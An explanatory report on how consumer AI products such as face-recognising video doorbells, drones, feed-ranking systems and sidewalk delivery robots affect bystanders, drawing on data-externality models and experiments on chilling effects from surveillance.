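# How Consumer AI Products Affect Bystanders: The Evidence and the Limits of Impact Assessment

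## Who bystanders are and how consumer AI products reach them

Consumer AI products are devices and services that people buy or use for their own purposes and that rely on machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on many examples. They include video doorbells that recognise faces, camera drones, the recommender systems that choose what appears in a social media feed, and sidewalk delivery robots. All of these also affect bystanders, who are people who did not buy them, do not use them and never agreed to them.

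A courier on a delivery round is a good example of a bystander. *Your Face on File* (SmarterArticles, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that its drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day. Some of the homes they visit have a video doorbell from Ring, an Amazon subsidiary, and since December 2025 Ring has let owners turn on a feature called Familiar Faces. When the feature is on, the camera photographs the courier as she approaches, and Ring's software measures her face and compares it with the faces on file. If the owner has given her a name, it appears on the owner's phone; otherwise, the software files her photograph without one. The courier has no Ring account, and nobody has asked for her consent.

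In *Just in Time for Holiday Deliveries* (2025), the office of US Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts named delivery drivers, including Amazon's own, as the people whose privacy Ring's facial recognition feature threatens most. Amazon (2025) told Markey, who had sent it a list of questions, that people who appear in someone else's recording should contact the device's owner. Markey objected in a follow-up letter that a courier would have to make a separate request to every home she visits. The dispute has since reached federal court, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*.

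The householder pays Ring and gets the alerts, while the courier loses a little anonymity. Economists call this loss an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction and is not in the price. Externalities can also be good. According to TBPN Digest's *Ring founder Jamie Siminoff* (2026), Siminoff announced a feature in January 2026 that sends camera data to a wildfire alert service. A neighbour with no camera might get an earlier warning because of it.

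The harm to any one person is often tiny. One scan at one door barely harms the courier, and she would struggle to describe the harm, but the total across all couriers and doors could be large. A diffuse harm is one spread thinly across many people, with no single event or victim that represents the whole.

Consumer AI products can also change what bystanders do. Unlike the courier, a volunteer canvassing for a political candidate can skip a house with a doorbell camera. If she does so because she would rather not be on camera, that is a chilling effect. The term refers to people holding back from lawful behaviour because they think they may be watched or may suffer for it. An impact assessment is a structured prediction of whom a system will affect and how, and it is supposed to identify such effects. The developer or operator usually writes it before putting the system to use. Some laws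 require one, and some companies write them as a matter of policy.

### How a doorbell puts a name to a face

Ring's feature and its equivalent on Google's Nest cameras, familiar face detection, work in much the same way. Software first checks the video for a face. When it finds one, a Ring camera takes a photograph and adds it to the owner's library, according to Ring's help page, *Familiar Faces (beta)*.

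The next step is to compute a faceprint from the image, usually by having a neural network turn the face into a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network so that the lists for two photographs of the same person are much closer together than the lists for photographs of different people. A person could not recognise a face from a faceprint, but a computer can use it to recognise someone months later in different clothes.

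The software then measures the distance between the new faceprint and each stored one, and treats two faceprints as the same person if the distance is below a set threshold. A loose threshold mistakes strangers for friends, and a strict one misses people the owner knows, for example when they wear a hat. The order of the steps matters more to bystanders than the threshold, because the software has to measure and compare a face before it can tell that the face belongs to a stranger. An owner who wants to recognise six relatives therefore has to scan everybody. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, made this point before the launch, and listed friends, canvassers, postal workers, delivery drivers, children selling cookies and perhaps people passing on the sidewalk among those who would be scanned.

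The last group is probably small at most houses. Ring says recognition works up to 9 feet away on its 2K cameras and 13 feet on its 4K ones, and works best when people walk straight towards the lens. Someone on the far side of a front garden is out of range, but someone passing a door that opens directly onto the street may be within it. A courier who walks up to the camera in daylight and stops is in nearly ideal conditions for recognition.

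Owners can then name any face in the library, which holds up to 50 profiles, and both companies expect them to name couriers. Ring's launch announcement, *Introducing Familiar Faces* (2025), gives "regular delivery drivers" as an example of people to add. Google's app asks the owner whether they know an unfamiliar face, and Google's *Learn about familiar face detection* suggests "mail carrier" as a description for someone whose name the owner does not know. Google also uses body size and clothing colour to recognise people when the face is out of view. Labels change the wording of alerts, and Ring owners can also filter their stored video by person, so naming a courier gives them a record of when that courier came to the door.

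Amazon and Ring have given differing accounts of how long the software keeps an unnamed face. Amazon told Markey that the feature removes data on unnamed faces after 30 days. Ring's help page gives the limit as 30 days without recognition, and under that wording a courier who comes every week would never reach it. In an earlier written reply to EFF, Ring (2025) tied deletion to the owner's video storage period, which runs from 30 to 180 days. That reply predates the launch, and the later documents all give 30 days, so 30 is the more likely figure. The software keeps a named face until the owner deletes it.

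Ring stores profiles on its own servers. Google's newer cameras store them on the device, while its older ones use the cloud. This difference is relevant to a larger worry that somebody could search many doorbells at once for one face. EFF asked Ring whether it could list every camera that had detected a given person if the police compelled it to, and whether it had discussed this with them. Ring answered both questions with a single "No." That answer is consistent with each owner having a separate library, but because all the libraries are on Ring's servers, their separation depends on how Ring has designed the system and whether it keeps that design.

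Familiar Faces is off by default. Ring does not offer it in Texas, Illinois, Quebec, or Portland, Oregon, because of the laws there. Amazon's *Introducing Familiar Faces* presents it to customers in the United Kingdom. Amazon also sells a nearly identical feature for Blink, its cheaper camera brand. Blink's help page, *AI Feature*, lists 720p cameras as compatible, so the technique no longer needs an expensive camera.

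### Drones, feeds, robots and glasses

A consumer camera drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that streams video to its pilot's phone or handset. Software holds it steady in wind, and on many models it can keep a chosen person in frame without any steering. Unlike a video doorbell, a drone can move to see over fences and into upstairs windows. Its operator may also be out of sight, whereas someone who objects to a doorbell can knock on the door. A person in a garden with a drone overhead usually cannot tell whether it is recording, where the lens is pointing or whom to ask.

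Recommender systems need no camera. They rank posts, videos or driving routes for each user, and social media platforms commonly rank by predicted engagement. In simplified form:

score = (a × chance of a like) + (b × chance of a reply) + (c × expected viewing time)

The platform chooses the weights a, b and c, and a model trained on past behaviour supplies the predictions. Suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10, and leave viewing time aside. A pleasant post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.2. A post attacking a local shopkeeper, with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, scores 0.45, so it ranks higher even though readers are half as likely to like it. The shopkeeper may not use the platform at all. The formula has no term for the effect on her, or on the people who live and work with the reader. Similarly, a navigation app that ranks routes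 by travel time alone ignores the effect on residents of a side street that has become a short cut.

Sidewalk robots are wheeled boxes, mostly knee to waist high, that carry food and groceries over short distances. Their software uses cameras and other sensors to detect kerbs, people and obstacles, predict where the people are heading, and plan a path among them. When the path is blocked, the robot slows or stops. This is the safe response, but on a narrow sidewalk it also leaves the robot in the way, so people coming towards it must step round it.

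Camera glasses, the newest product closely related to these, look like ordinary glasses but have a camera and a microphone in the frame, often with an AI assistant. *Smart glasses* (2026), a warning from the French data protection authority CNIL, explains that when a wearer asks the assistant to describe the scene or translate what the person opposite is saying, the request activates the camera or microphone, and the assistant uses that person's face or voice to produce its answer. Glasses film whatever the wearer looks at, whereas a phone has to be taken out and pointed at something. Some models have a light that shows when they are recording, but CNIL considers such signals insufficient because they are visible only at short range and are missing altogether for some uses. It fears that people who can never rule out being recorded will gradually come to censor themselves permanently, but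 it offers no measurement of this predicted chilling effect.

### Four routes to the bystander

Being observed or recognised is the most familiar of the four routes. It can happen to a courier at a video doorbell, a sunbather under a drone, or a person sitting across the table from someone wearing camera glasses. Bystanders do not have to do anything to be observed or recognised, and may never find out that it happened.

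Delivery robots affect bystanders by taking up space. When a parent with a pushchair meets a robot between a wall and a parked car, one of them has to give way. Drivers wait while robots cross the road. These effects would be the same if the robots kept no images, so privacy law does little to address them.

A product can also change how its users treat other people. Nest cameras notify the owner about people they do not recognise. An owner who receives these alerts all day may become warier of strangers or stop opening the door to them. Someone who has spent an hour viewing the online attack on the shopkeeper may be curt with her the next morning. These bystanders deal only with another person, and the shopkeeper has no way to trace the curtness to a ranking formula.

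Finally, consumer AI products affect bystanders through norms and markets. Once most doors on a street have cameras, being recorded there becomes normal and anyone who objects seems odd. Amazon told Markey that 2,723 US police departments use the service that lets public agencies communicate with residents through Ring's Neighbors app (Ring says it shares no biometric data there). Any effect this has on local policing also reaches residents who don't own Ring devices. In the delivery market, according to Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026), a company announcement, robot delivery costs $3 to $4 less than delivery by a human rider. If that is right, the price difference will affect riders' pay or hours, even for riders who have never encountered a robot, and removing any single device would not change that.

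The ways consumer AI products reach bystanders leave very different evidence. Recognition leaves a file on a server or memory chip. Stepping aside for a robot leaves no record unless a researcher is there to see it, and a shift in norms has no clear before and after to document.

### How many are in use

Delivery robots make up the smallest of these fleets. Starship reported in April 2026 that it had more than 3,000 of them at over 300 locations in eight countries, making over 125,000 road crossings a day, or about 40 per robot. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Starship's American competitor Serve Robotics operated in 44 cities in 14 states. Serve Robotics (2026) says it has deployed more than 2,000 robots, but an average of only 792 made deliveries each day in the second quarter, up from 160 a year earlier, and that count includes indoor robots in hospitals. The growth may not last.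 In August Serve cut its 2026 revenue forecast to between $9 million and $10 million, five weeks after S&P Global had reported that analysts expected $26 million. Most people have never stepped round one of these robots, but students at the more than 65 US campuses where Starship operates may do so several times a day, so local density is a better guide to the effect on bystanders than the national total.

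Unit counts are less informative for the other products. A drone that is owned but not flown reaches no bystanders. Recommender systems are services, so there are no units to count, and platforms don't register their bystanders, who are the people around their users. CNIL is concerned about the future spread of camera glasses, and warns that at their fairly moderate price they could saturate social space with sensors.

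Doorbells are the best counted. Parks Associates' *Cameras at the Crossroads*, from early 2026, estimates that 27% of US internet households, about 33 million homes, own a video doorbell. PetaPixel's *39% of Americans Now Have a Video Doorbell at Home* (April 2026) reports a higher figure from a Reviews.org survey of 1,000 US adults, with about a third also owning an outdoor smart camera. Sampling error in a survey of that size is around three percentage points, so the gap more likely comes from whom each firm asked and how. Siminoff said in January that Ring alone had passed 100 million cameras worldwide, and SmarterArticles reports that Apple announced its own face-recognising doorbell and cameras in October.

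If the courier's 150 stops are typical American homes, the two surveys imply that she encounters roughly 40 to 60 video doorbells a day. Fewer of them will scan her face. On a Ring doorbell, face scanning requires a 2K or 4K camera, a paid subscription and an owner who has switched the feature on, and surveys of doorbell ownership don't count how many doorbells meet those conditions.

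## Why markets and consent miss bystanders, and why people hold back

The courier's small loss at each door is an externality. About a century ago, the British economist Arthur Pigou explained in *The Economics of Welfare* that markets leave such losses uncorrected because it isn't practical to make sellers compensate the outsiders they harm, or to charge the outsiders they help.

In Pigou's examples, a lamp at the door of a private house also lights the street, while a factory in a residential district spoils the neighbourhood. Builders consider only their own returns, so a town gets too few such lamps and too many such factories. Ring's wildfire alerts resemble the lamp, and its scans of couriers resemble the factory, though on a much smaller scale. Pigou noted that the buyer and seller cannot fix the problem by rewriting their contract, because the person harmed is not a party to it. He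 proposed taxes and subsidies, but Faivre and Cen (2026) warn in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that taxes may be a poor fit for rights-based harms such as privacy loss.

In principle the courier and the householder could strike their own deal, but bargaining would cost the courier far more than she could gain. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued against Pigou that people would bargain their way to an efficient outcome if bargaining cost nothing. Suppose ten doorbells a day scan the courier and each scan costs her one cent's worth of privacy. Over 250 working days she loses $25, which would not pay for her time negotiating with even a few householders. Across 100,000 couriers, though, the loss is $2.5 million a year.

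### What one person's data gives away about another

A camera records the courier directly, but companies can also learn about people whose data they have never collected, because people resemble their relatives, friends and neighbours. Economists call this a data externality. *Privacy and Personal Data Collection with Information Externalities* (Choi, Jeon and Kim, 2019) gives the example of genetic testing, citing an estimate that once 2% of a population has taken a DNA test, researchers could identify nearly everyone else in it.

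*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models how much information about a person leaks to a platform. Each person has a trait that the platform would like to know, and sharing data gives the platform a noisy signal of it. The model measures the information leaked about a person by how much the shared data reduces the average squared error of the platform's best guess of that person's trait.

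Suppose two sisters, Ana and Ruth, come from a population whose political leanings have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The correlation between the sisters' leanings is 0.8, which is deliberately high. Ana uses a social media platform and Ruth does not. Before Ana shares anything, the platform's best guess for each sister is 0, and its uncertainty about each, measured as variance, is 1.

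Ana's activity then gives the platform a signal equal to her true leaning plus random noise with a variance of 1. The signal's own variance is 1 + 1 = 2. To find how much the signal reveals about a trait, square the covariance of the two (a measure of how far they move together) and divide by the signal's variance:

- about Ana: 1² / 2 = 0.50
- about Ruth: 0.8² / 2 = 0.32

The platform has learned nearly two-thirds as much about Ruth, who has never opened the site, as about Ana.

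Ana agreed to the 0.50 that her data reveals about herself, but nobody asked Ruth about the 0.32 it reveals about her. The platform would ask for Ruth's consent only if she signed up, when it had already learned the 0.32. If she then shared the same kind of signal, her data would reveal a further (1 − 0.32)² / (2 − 0.32) = 0.275, for a total of 0.595. Her consent therefore covers less than half of what the platform can learn about her.

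The leak also lowers the price of her data. A platform that wanted to buy Ruth's signal would have to compensate her for 0.50 units of lost privacy if Ana had shared nothing, but for only 0.275 once Ana has shared. People may therefore have a good reason to sell their data cheaply, because most of the information is already out, an explanation that also appears in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Low prices for personal data don't prove that people care little about privacy or do not understand what they are selling.

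Such trades can leave people worse off overall. Suppose each unit of information is worth 1 to the platform, while Ana values a unit of her privacy at 0.5 and Ruth values hers at 3. The platform buys Ana's data for 0.25, which exactly covers her loss, and gets 0.50 units of information about Ana and 0.32 about Ruth. This information is worth 0.82, so the platform gains 0.57. Ruth loses 3 × 0.32 = 0.96, so the deal reduces total value by 0.39 even though Ana and the platform both agreed to it. In the model, the market works properly if the people who care most about privacy have traits unrelated to anyone else's, but hardly anyone with a family meets this condition. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem either.

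Most people are less alike than these sisters. If the correlation between Ruth and a stranger of similar age and background is 0.3, the stranger's data leaks only 0.3² / 2 = 0.045 about her. But if 100 such people share their data, each with a correlation of 0.3 with Ruth and with one another, the leak by Acemoglu and colleagues' formula is 0.28. That is almost as much as her sister gave away, though Ruth could not reasonably complain about what any of the 100 did. The leak can never exceed 0.3, however many people join.

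### Why consent does not fix it

A platform can even profit from the spillover. Choi and colleagues modelled a monopoly whose data collection bothers its users and, to a lesser degree, people who do not use it. To keep a user, the platform must leave her at least as well off as she would be if she quit. Quitting would not fully restore her privacy, because the remaining users' data would still reveal information about her. The platform therefore has to compensate her only for the extra privacy she loses by staying.

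Suppose that 60% of people use a platform, and that collecting one more type of data does 1 unit of harm to each user and 0.5 to each non-user. The average harm per person is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The platform compensates each user for only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, because a user who left would still suffer the other 0.5. It pays non-users nothing, so it pays an average of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 per person. If the data earns it 0.4 per person, it will collect the data even though the total harm is twice what it earns.

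This happens in the model even though every user understands exactly what she is agreeing to, which suggests that clearer privacy notices will not be enough. Opt-in rules may not be enough either, because a platform that can offer a discount to people who opt in can collect the same data and earn the same profit as before the rule. Forbidding the discount helps, but it may still leave too much collection where spillovers are strong, and Choi and colleagues think an outright ban may be necessary for some data.

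Refusing to share data can also reveal information about a person. Some car insurers offer a discount to drivers who let a device track how they drive. Careful drivers are the most likely to accept, so insurers can infer that those who decline are riskier and charge them more.

These models simplify a great deal. Nobody knows the true price of Ruth's privacy, and the platform's gain may not be a fair measure of the benefit to society. Some data externalities are also good. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) note in *The Economics of Social Data* that one driver's location data helps others nearby judge the traffic, and that whether the effect is good or bad depends on the data and its use. In Choi and colleagues' model, the platform no longer collects too much data when the effects on non-users are beneficial. Removing names gives little protection, however. In Bergemann and colleagues' model,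 a data broker facing similar consumers prefers to collect anonymous data, because a seller can still use it to learn what the group will pay.

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, distinguishes rules that empower people, chiefly by requiring their consent, from rules that protect them regardless of what they agree to, such as limits on using data for new purposes. Consent rules cannot help Ruth, and they help the courier only if someone asks for her consent at every door, but protective rules could in principle help both.

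### Why watched people hold back

Ruth's loss happens whether or not she ever hears about it, but people hold back only if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that someone may be watching. A dummy doorbell camera could put off a canvasser who would not notice a well-hidden real one. Researchers disagree about how the belief that they may be watched affects people's behavior.

In 1978, the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer set out the classic explanation, a legal one, for why people hold back. People with something lawful to say cannot be sure that a court will find it lawful, and defending a case is expensive even for the winner. Suppose a canvasser values knocking on one more door at $2, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the doorbell footage will lead to a trespass complaint that costs her $5,000. The expected cost is $5, so she walks past, even though knocking would have been legal.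 Schauer argued that when courts must risk a mistake, they should risk protecting too much speech rather than suppressing lawful speech.

This account works well when people could face a real penalty. *The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) describes a graduate student who wanted to comment on a 2020 US order suspending some visa renewals but kept quiet for fear of harming their own renewal. The account works less well for doorbells, since most householders have no power to punish anyone.

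Jonathon Penney (2025), in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to his book on chilling effects, calls the legal account too narrow and says that little evidence supports much of it. He treats chilling effects as a powerful form of conformity, an idea he developed in an earlier article, *Understanding Chilling Effects*. In his account, people who feel threatened do what they think others expect of them because it is safer not to stand out, and they may not notice they are doing it. Penney names four factors behind the effect: observation, uncertainty about the rules, threats aimed at a particular person, and the power of whoever is behind those threats. He says that each added threat makes the effect stronger.

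In Penney's account, people may change what they say instead of falling silent. The canvasser might still knock on doors but give a blander speech. Conformity can also push people towards extremes if their group expects extreme talk.

In 1975, the psychologists Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo studied surveillance as a loss of anonymity. People tend to feel less restrained when nobody can pick them out of a crowd, which psychologists call deindividuation. Surveillance removes that anonymity, so people who feel identifiable become more guarded. White and Zimbardo also considered reactance, the urge to push back when someone threatens one's freedom, which could make some people more outspoken. Their account is especially relevant to face recognition, which can attach a name to a stranger whom an ordinary camera would only record.

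Büchi and colleagues wanted a chain of causes that researchers could test. Their subject is dataveillance, the continuous, automated collection and analysis of the data people leave behind, and they borrow from the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological model of how attitudes and expectations shape what people intend to do. The chain has five steps:

1. A data scandal, a news story or an uncannily well-aimed advertisement makes dataveillance salient, meaning that it comes readily to mind.
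2. The person's sense of being watched increases.
3. She thinks it likelier that something bad will come of what she writes or searches for.
4. Her attitude to doing it becomes less favourable.
5. Her intention weakens, and she holds back.

Each step is stronger for some people than for others. A citizen and a visa holder may read the same story and feel equally watched, but the visa holder has more reason to expect harm. The model covers people's own digital communication. Büchi and colleagues do not extend it to a canvasser at a front door, but the extension is plausible, with the visible camera taking the place of the news story.

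### The case that people get used to it

Penney acknowledges that many lawyers and social scientists suspect chilling effects are temporary or trivial, if they exist at all. The best version of this view is that people react to a new device and then learn from experience. Suppose the canvasser starts out thinking that 1 in 20 doors with cameras will bring her trouble, and believes it as firmly as if she had already visited 20 such doors and had trouble at one. After 180 more visits without trouble, her estimate falls to 1 in 200. A courier who started with the same belief and passed 40 to 60 doorbells a day would reach that estimate within a week. The step model also supports this view, because people who stop expecting bad outcomes have less reason to hold back. Büchi and colleagues themselves expect the sharp reaction after a scandal to subside quickly.

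Some changes in behaviour are also welcome. If a camera deters a thief from taking a parcel, that is a clear gain, and it is not a chilling effect because the term covers only lawful behaviour. Neighbours without cameras may benefit too, as they do from Pigou's lamp, unless the thief steals from them instead. A householder who stops shouting at couriers because the doorbell records sound has changed lawful behaviour for the better. Penney accepts that chilling effects can be good as well as bad, so counting changes in behaviour does not by itself measure harm.

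But the learning argument depends on feedback. The canvasser can conclude that cameras are mostly harmless because she would probably hear about a complaint. The student with the visa would learn very little from years without visible trouble, because an official who held a post against an applicant might never mention it.

Büchi and colleagues hypothesize that open communication in a society usually doesn't recover fully after a scandal. For example, if a scandal lowers it from 100 to 90 and it then climbs back to 99, five such scandals would leave it at 95, although each recovery would look almost complete at the time. The loss would be larger if the next scandal arrived before people had recovered from the last one. This hypothesis is hard to test because a loss of 1 in 100 is very hard to tell from no loss.

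Public calm may also reflect resignation. People who feel powerless can stop reacting while still objecting, and a canvasser who has dropped a street from her round no longer has occasion to feel uneasy there. Users who get used to a service at least get some benefit from it. The Zurich researchers behind the step model have since studied beneficial experiences of dataveillance among YouTube users, according to their project page, *The Chilling Effects of Dataveillance*. Bystanders often have to adapt without any such benefit. Adaptation also does nothing about the data externality. Ruth may become relaxed about her sister's platform, but it will still hold just as much information about her.

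### What each account predicts

The accounts lead to different expectations about who changes, how much and for how long.

| Account | Who changes most | How much | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by uncertain punishment | People with a lot to lose and an unclear legal position | In line with the feared penalty and its perceived likelihood | Until the rules become clear |
| Conformity to norms | People whose views or habits differ from what others expect | More with each added threat, and towards the norm, which may not mean silence | As long as the pressure lasts, often unnoticed |
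| Loss of anonymity | People the watcher could not previously identify | More when the device can name them, though some may push back | As long as they feel identifiable |
| Step model | People who have just had a reminder of dataveillance and expect harm from it | A sharp drop, then a small remainder | Briefly for the most part, with remainders that add up |
| Adaptation | Anyone new to the device | Less with each uneventful encounter | Until the device is familiar |

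Some of these predictions conflict, so researchers can test them against each other. Suppose a town announces that canvassers may lawfully knock on any door that has no sign forbidding it. If canvassers avoided houses with cameras because they feared punishment, they should come back. If they were conforming, many will still stay away, because they are just as conspicuous as before.

Researchers could test the anonymity account on a street that already has cameras, when owners switch on face recognition. If the account is right, strangers who know about the change should become more guarded even if they fear no penalty. The regular courier should change less, because most householders already recognise her. She can't skip a house as the canvasser can, so researchers would have to look for other changes, such as talking less at the door or no longer resting on the step.

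Adaptation and the step model are the hardest pair to separate, since both predict a quick drop followed by a long recovery. Under adaptation behaviour returns to 100, while under the step model it returns only to 99. To tell them apart, a study would have to follow people through several scandals or new devices and measure their behaviour precisely enough to detect a 1% loss.

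## Controlled experiments on being watched and on living among users

In a controlled experiment, researchers decide at random who sees or does what, so the groups should differ on average only in that respect. Such an experiment is the most direct way to test whether people hold back because they think someone may be watching. Most of these experiments have been done on screens with users of online services, so applying the results to a courier or a canvasser takes some care.

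### Nineteen prompts in six weeks

The Zurich researchers behind the step model have also run the most thorough test of it. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, followed 827 people, representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, for six weeks in autumn 2023. Participants thought the study was about how they read news. An app showed them 19 notifications, each with a short article on a sensitive topic such as online dating or health apps. Each time, they had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned dataveillance. For example, the ordinary article on one topic reported a new abortion ban in some US states, and the dataveillance version reported that women were deleting period-tracking apps because of what their data might reveal.

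After each article, participants rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on its topic online. They also said whether they felt comfortable searching for information about it, and those who said yes had to paste in a link they had found. Some topics also came with a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against Covid, which they could decline to answer.

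Comfort with sharing an opinion was 0.17 points lower after an article about dataveillance than after an ordinary one. The gap between women and men in the sample was about twice as large, at 0.36 points. The dataveillance article also lowered the odds of feeling comfortable searching by 13% and the odds of answering the personal question by 23%. For someone with a 50% chance of feeling comfortable searching, a 13% fall in the odds lowers that chance to about 47%.

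These are within-person effects, which compare the same person at different moments, whereas between-person effects compare different people. Suppose Max happened to get 15 dataveillance articles and Eva got 11. If the articles' effect lasts and adds up, Max should be more guarded than Eva over the six weeks. Festic and colleagues tested this for all three outcomes and found a significant difference only for searching (p = 0.031). They conclude that chilling effects are mainly immediate reactions to a situation.

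The between-person test was weak, though, because everyone had the same 70% chance. Nearly four in five participants should have received between 11 and 15 dataveillance articles, and no group received none. For opinion sharing, the estimated gap between someone who saw only dataveillance articles and someone who saw none is 0.42 points, with a margin of error of about 0.5. If each article affected only the answers that followed it, the gap would be 0.17. The estimate is consistent with a gap of that size, with no gap, and with a lasting effect several times as large. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the step model's prediction that small losses accumulate.

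The changes over time are also hard to interpret. Comfort with sharing opinions rose by about 0.23 points over the 19 prompts, a larger change than the drop caused by a single dataveillance article. This rise may not show adaptation, because participants also felt more watched and became less willing to answer personal questions. They may just have got used to the opinion question.

In the step model, people hold back because they feel more watched, but the dataveillance articles raised that feeling by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, about a quarter of the size of the drop in comfort. The articles may have worked mostly by alerting readers to a specific danger, that an app's data could be used against women, whether or not the readers felt more watched themselves. If so, the result is better evidence of how people respond to news of misuse than of how they respond to the mere presence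 of a camera.

The effect also varied between people. The model's estimates for individuals ranged from a drop of about 0.50 points to a rise of 0.17, and a few people became more comfortable after reading about dataveillance, which reactance could explain. The researchers found no consistent sign that age, gender or education made people more susceptible. In focus groups with 33 of the participants, some said they held back less in the study than in everyday life because they trusted the university.

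### A reminder in Kazakhstan

People in Kazakhstan can be punished severely for political speech, and authorities arrested thousands after mass protests in January 2022. For *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people in the country online in November 2023. One group first read that the government might be able to see what they did online. Another read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group saw only standard instructions.

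All of them then had to say whether three things were justified, or choose "prefer not to answer": protesting for political change, helping Russia avoid Western sanctions, and Russia's war in Ukraine. About 30% of the control group refused each question. The reminder of surveillance raised refusals by 3.3 percentage points on average. It had no effect on refusals of a harmless fourth question about working more than 50 hours a week, so it did not simply make people less cooperative.

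The increase came mainly from the protest question, the most sensitive of the three. Refusals rose by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign news and by 0.9 points among those who did not. This fits deterrence, because people who know more about the risks have more reason to be careful. But Karpa also points out that people who did not follow foreign news refused more often to begin with, so their refusals may have had less room to rise.

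The promise of encryption made no measurable difference. Karpa suggests that people react more to losing privacy than to gaining it, though the reassurance may also have been a weaker message than the warning. Participants may also have doubted that their answers were untraceable, because Karpa's team paid them through their phone numbers and Kazakhstan requires people to register SIM cards with an ID.

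### Cookie notices, advertisements and lessons

Tracking by companies can also make people hold back. Elizabeth Stoycheff (2023), a communication researcher at Wayne State University, showed 540 Americans a website's privacy policy that mentioned either content moderation or cookies, the small files that let sites track visitors. Both versions produced negative feelings, but only the one mentioning cookies produced a chilling effect. Adding a national security justification reduced some of the fear but not the chilling effect. Stoycheff reports in The Conversation that people who saw a cookie notice said they were less willing to voice opinions, look things up or challenge prevailing views.

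Participants still reacted to cookie notices, which are among the most familiar signs of surveillance, and this is some evidence against complete adaptation. But they stated their intentions just after reading the notice, and they may have forgotten it a minute later.

The type of surveillance seems to matter as well. *Ethical side-effect of dataveillance in advertising* (Strycharz and Segijn, 2024) reports an experiment with 536 people in the United States and the Netherlands on different ways of collecting data for advertising. Most of the chilling came from watermarking, in which a sound that people cannot hear lets a phone's microphone detect what is on television. Chilling was more common among the Americans. The same researchers had found a similar difference in a survey, *Chilling Effects as a Result of Corporate Surveillance in Digital Communication* (2024), where the Americans were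 more inclined to change their habits and the Dutch were more inclined to watch extra television. Stricter privacy law may protect the Dutch from having to change their behaviour, or give them a false sense of control.

Asking for consent can have a chilling effect of its own. In *Sharing is Daring*, Hermstrüwer and Dickert offered people money for permission to publish information about them. Just making this choice prominent led them to comply more with social norms, even though the only immediate risk was publicity on a Google website. A right to have the information deleted later did not reduce the effect. Using a sign at the front door to ask couriers to consent to face recognition might therefore make them more guarded than the camera alone would.

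But telling people about data collection does not always chill their behavior. Stubenvoll and Binder (2024), in *Is knowledge power?*, taught 500 Austrian students, most of them women, either facts about data collection or practical ways to protect themselves. Neither had a significant effect on what the students did, as measured by browser histories, which are better evidence than statements about comfort. Those who learned the facts reported fewer chilling effects over time. With 500 people, the study could have missed a small effect, but Stoycheff's findings suggest another reason the results differ. Cookie notices made people angry and afraid, and a lesson may inform people without provoking those emotions.

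### Pictures of eyes

Psychologists have also studied how people behave when something in their surroundings seems to watch them, usually by showing them a picture of a pair of eyes. In an early study by the biologist Melissa Bateson and colleagues, people paid more for tea and coffee in a university tea room when the picture above the honesty box showed eyes instead of flowers.

In *Watching eyes on potential litter can reduce littering*, Bateson, Robinson and colleagues (2015) attached leaflets to parked bicycles on a campus in two experiments. Cyclists' odds of dropping a leaflet on the ground were 68% to 78% lower if it had a picture of eyes on it. For example, if half the cyclists would drop a plain leaflet, about 18% to 24% would drop one with eyes. Having real people nearby reduced littering by at least as much.

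Experiments on generosity have found less evidence that being watched changes behavior. In *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, 355 people played a dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. Neither pictures of eyes nor a public setting made players give more, although those in the public setting felt more observed. The sample gave a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one found in an earlier study. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* also reports no effect on online donations to charity.

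Meta-analyses of the two kinds of experiment have produced conflicting results. Stefanie Northover and colleagues found in 2017 that pictures of eyes did not reliably make people more generous. A later meta-analysis found a robust reduction in antisocial behaviour, according to *Watching eyes do not stop dogs stealing food*. Pictures of eyes may be better at preventing bad behaviour than at encouraging good behaviour. According to the same paper, the effect also seems to be weaker in places where people are already likely to be watched. If cameras work the same way, a first camera on a quiet path would change behaviour more than another camera on a busy street that already has several.

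For doorbell cameras, these experiments are better evidence of deterrence than of chilling. They studied littering, which breaks a rule as stealing a parcel does, and generosity, which a watcher might encourage. None tested whether eyes stop people from doing something lawful that they wanted to do, such as canvassing or resting on a step.

### From the screen to the doorstep

The experiments differ in whether the researchers recorded what people said about themselves or what they did.

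| Experiment | Subjects | What varied | Said or did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festic and colleagues | 827 Swiss internet users | Mention of dataveillance in news articles | Mostly said | Comfort with sharing opinions down 0.17 points out of 5 |
| Karpa | 5,025 people in Kazakhstan | Reminder of state surveillance | Did (refused to answer) | Refusals up 3.3 points |
| Stoycheff | 540 Americans | Cookies or content moderation | Said | Chilling from cookies only |
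| Stubenvoll and Binder | 500 Austrian students | Knowledge about data collection | Both | No significant effect on behaviour |
| Bateson and colleagues | Cyclists on a campus | Eyes on a leaflet | Did (littered) | Odds of littering down 68% to 78% |
| *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* | 355 players | Eyes or a public setting | Did (gave money) | No effect |

It is easy to say that one feels uncomfortable, and a person who feels uncomfortable can still post. The measures also differ too much for effect sizes to be meaningfully compared. A validated questionnaire for chilling effects in media use appeared only in May 2026, in *Development and validation of the chilling effects in media scale*.

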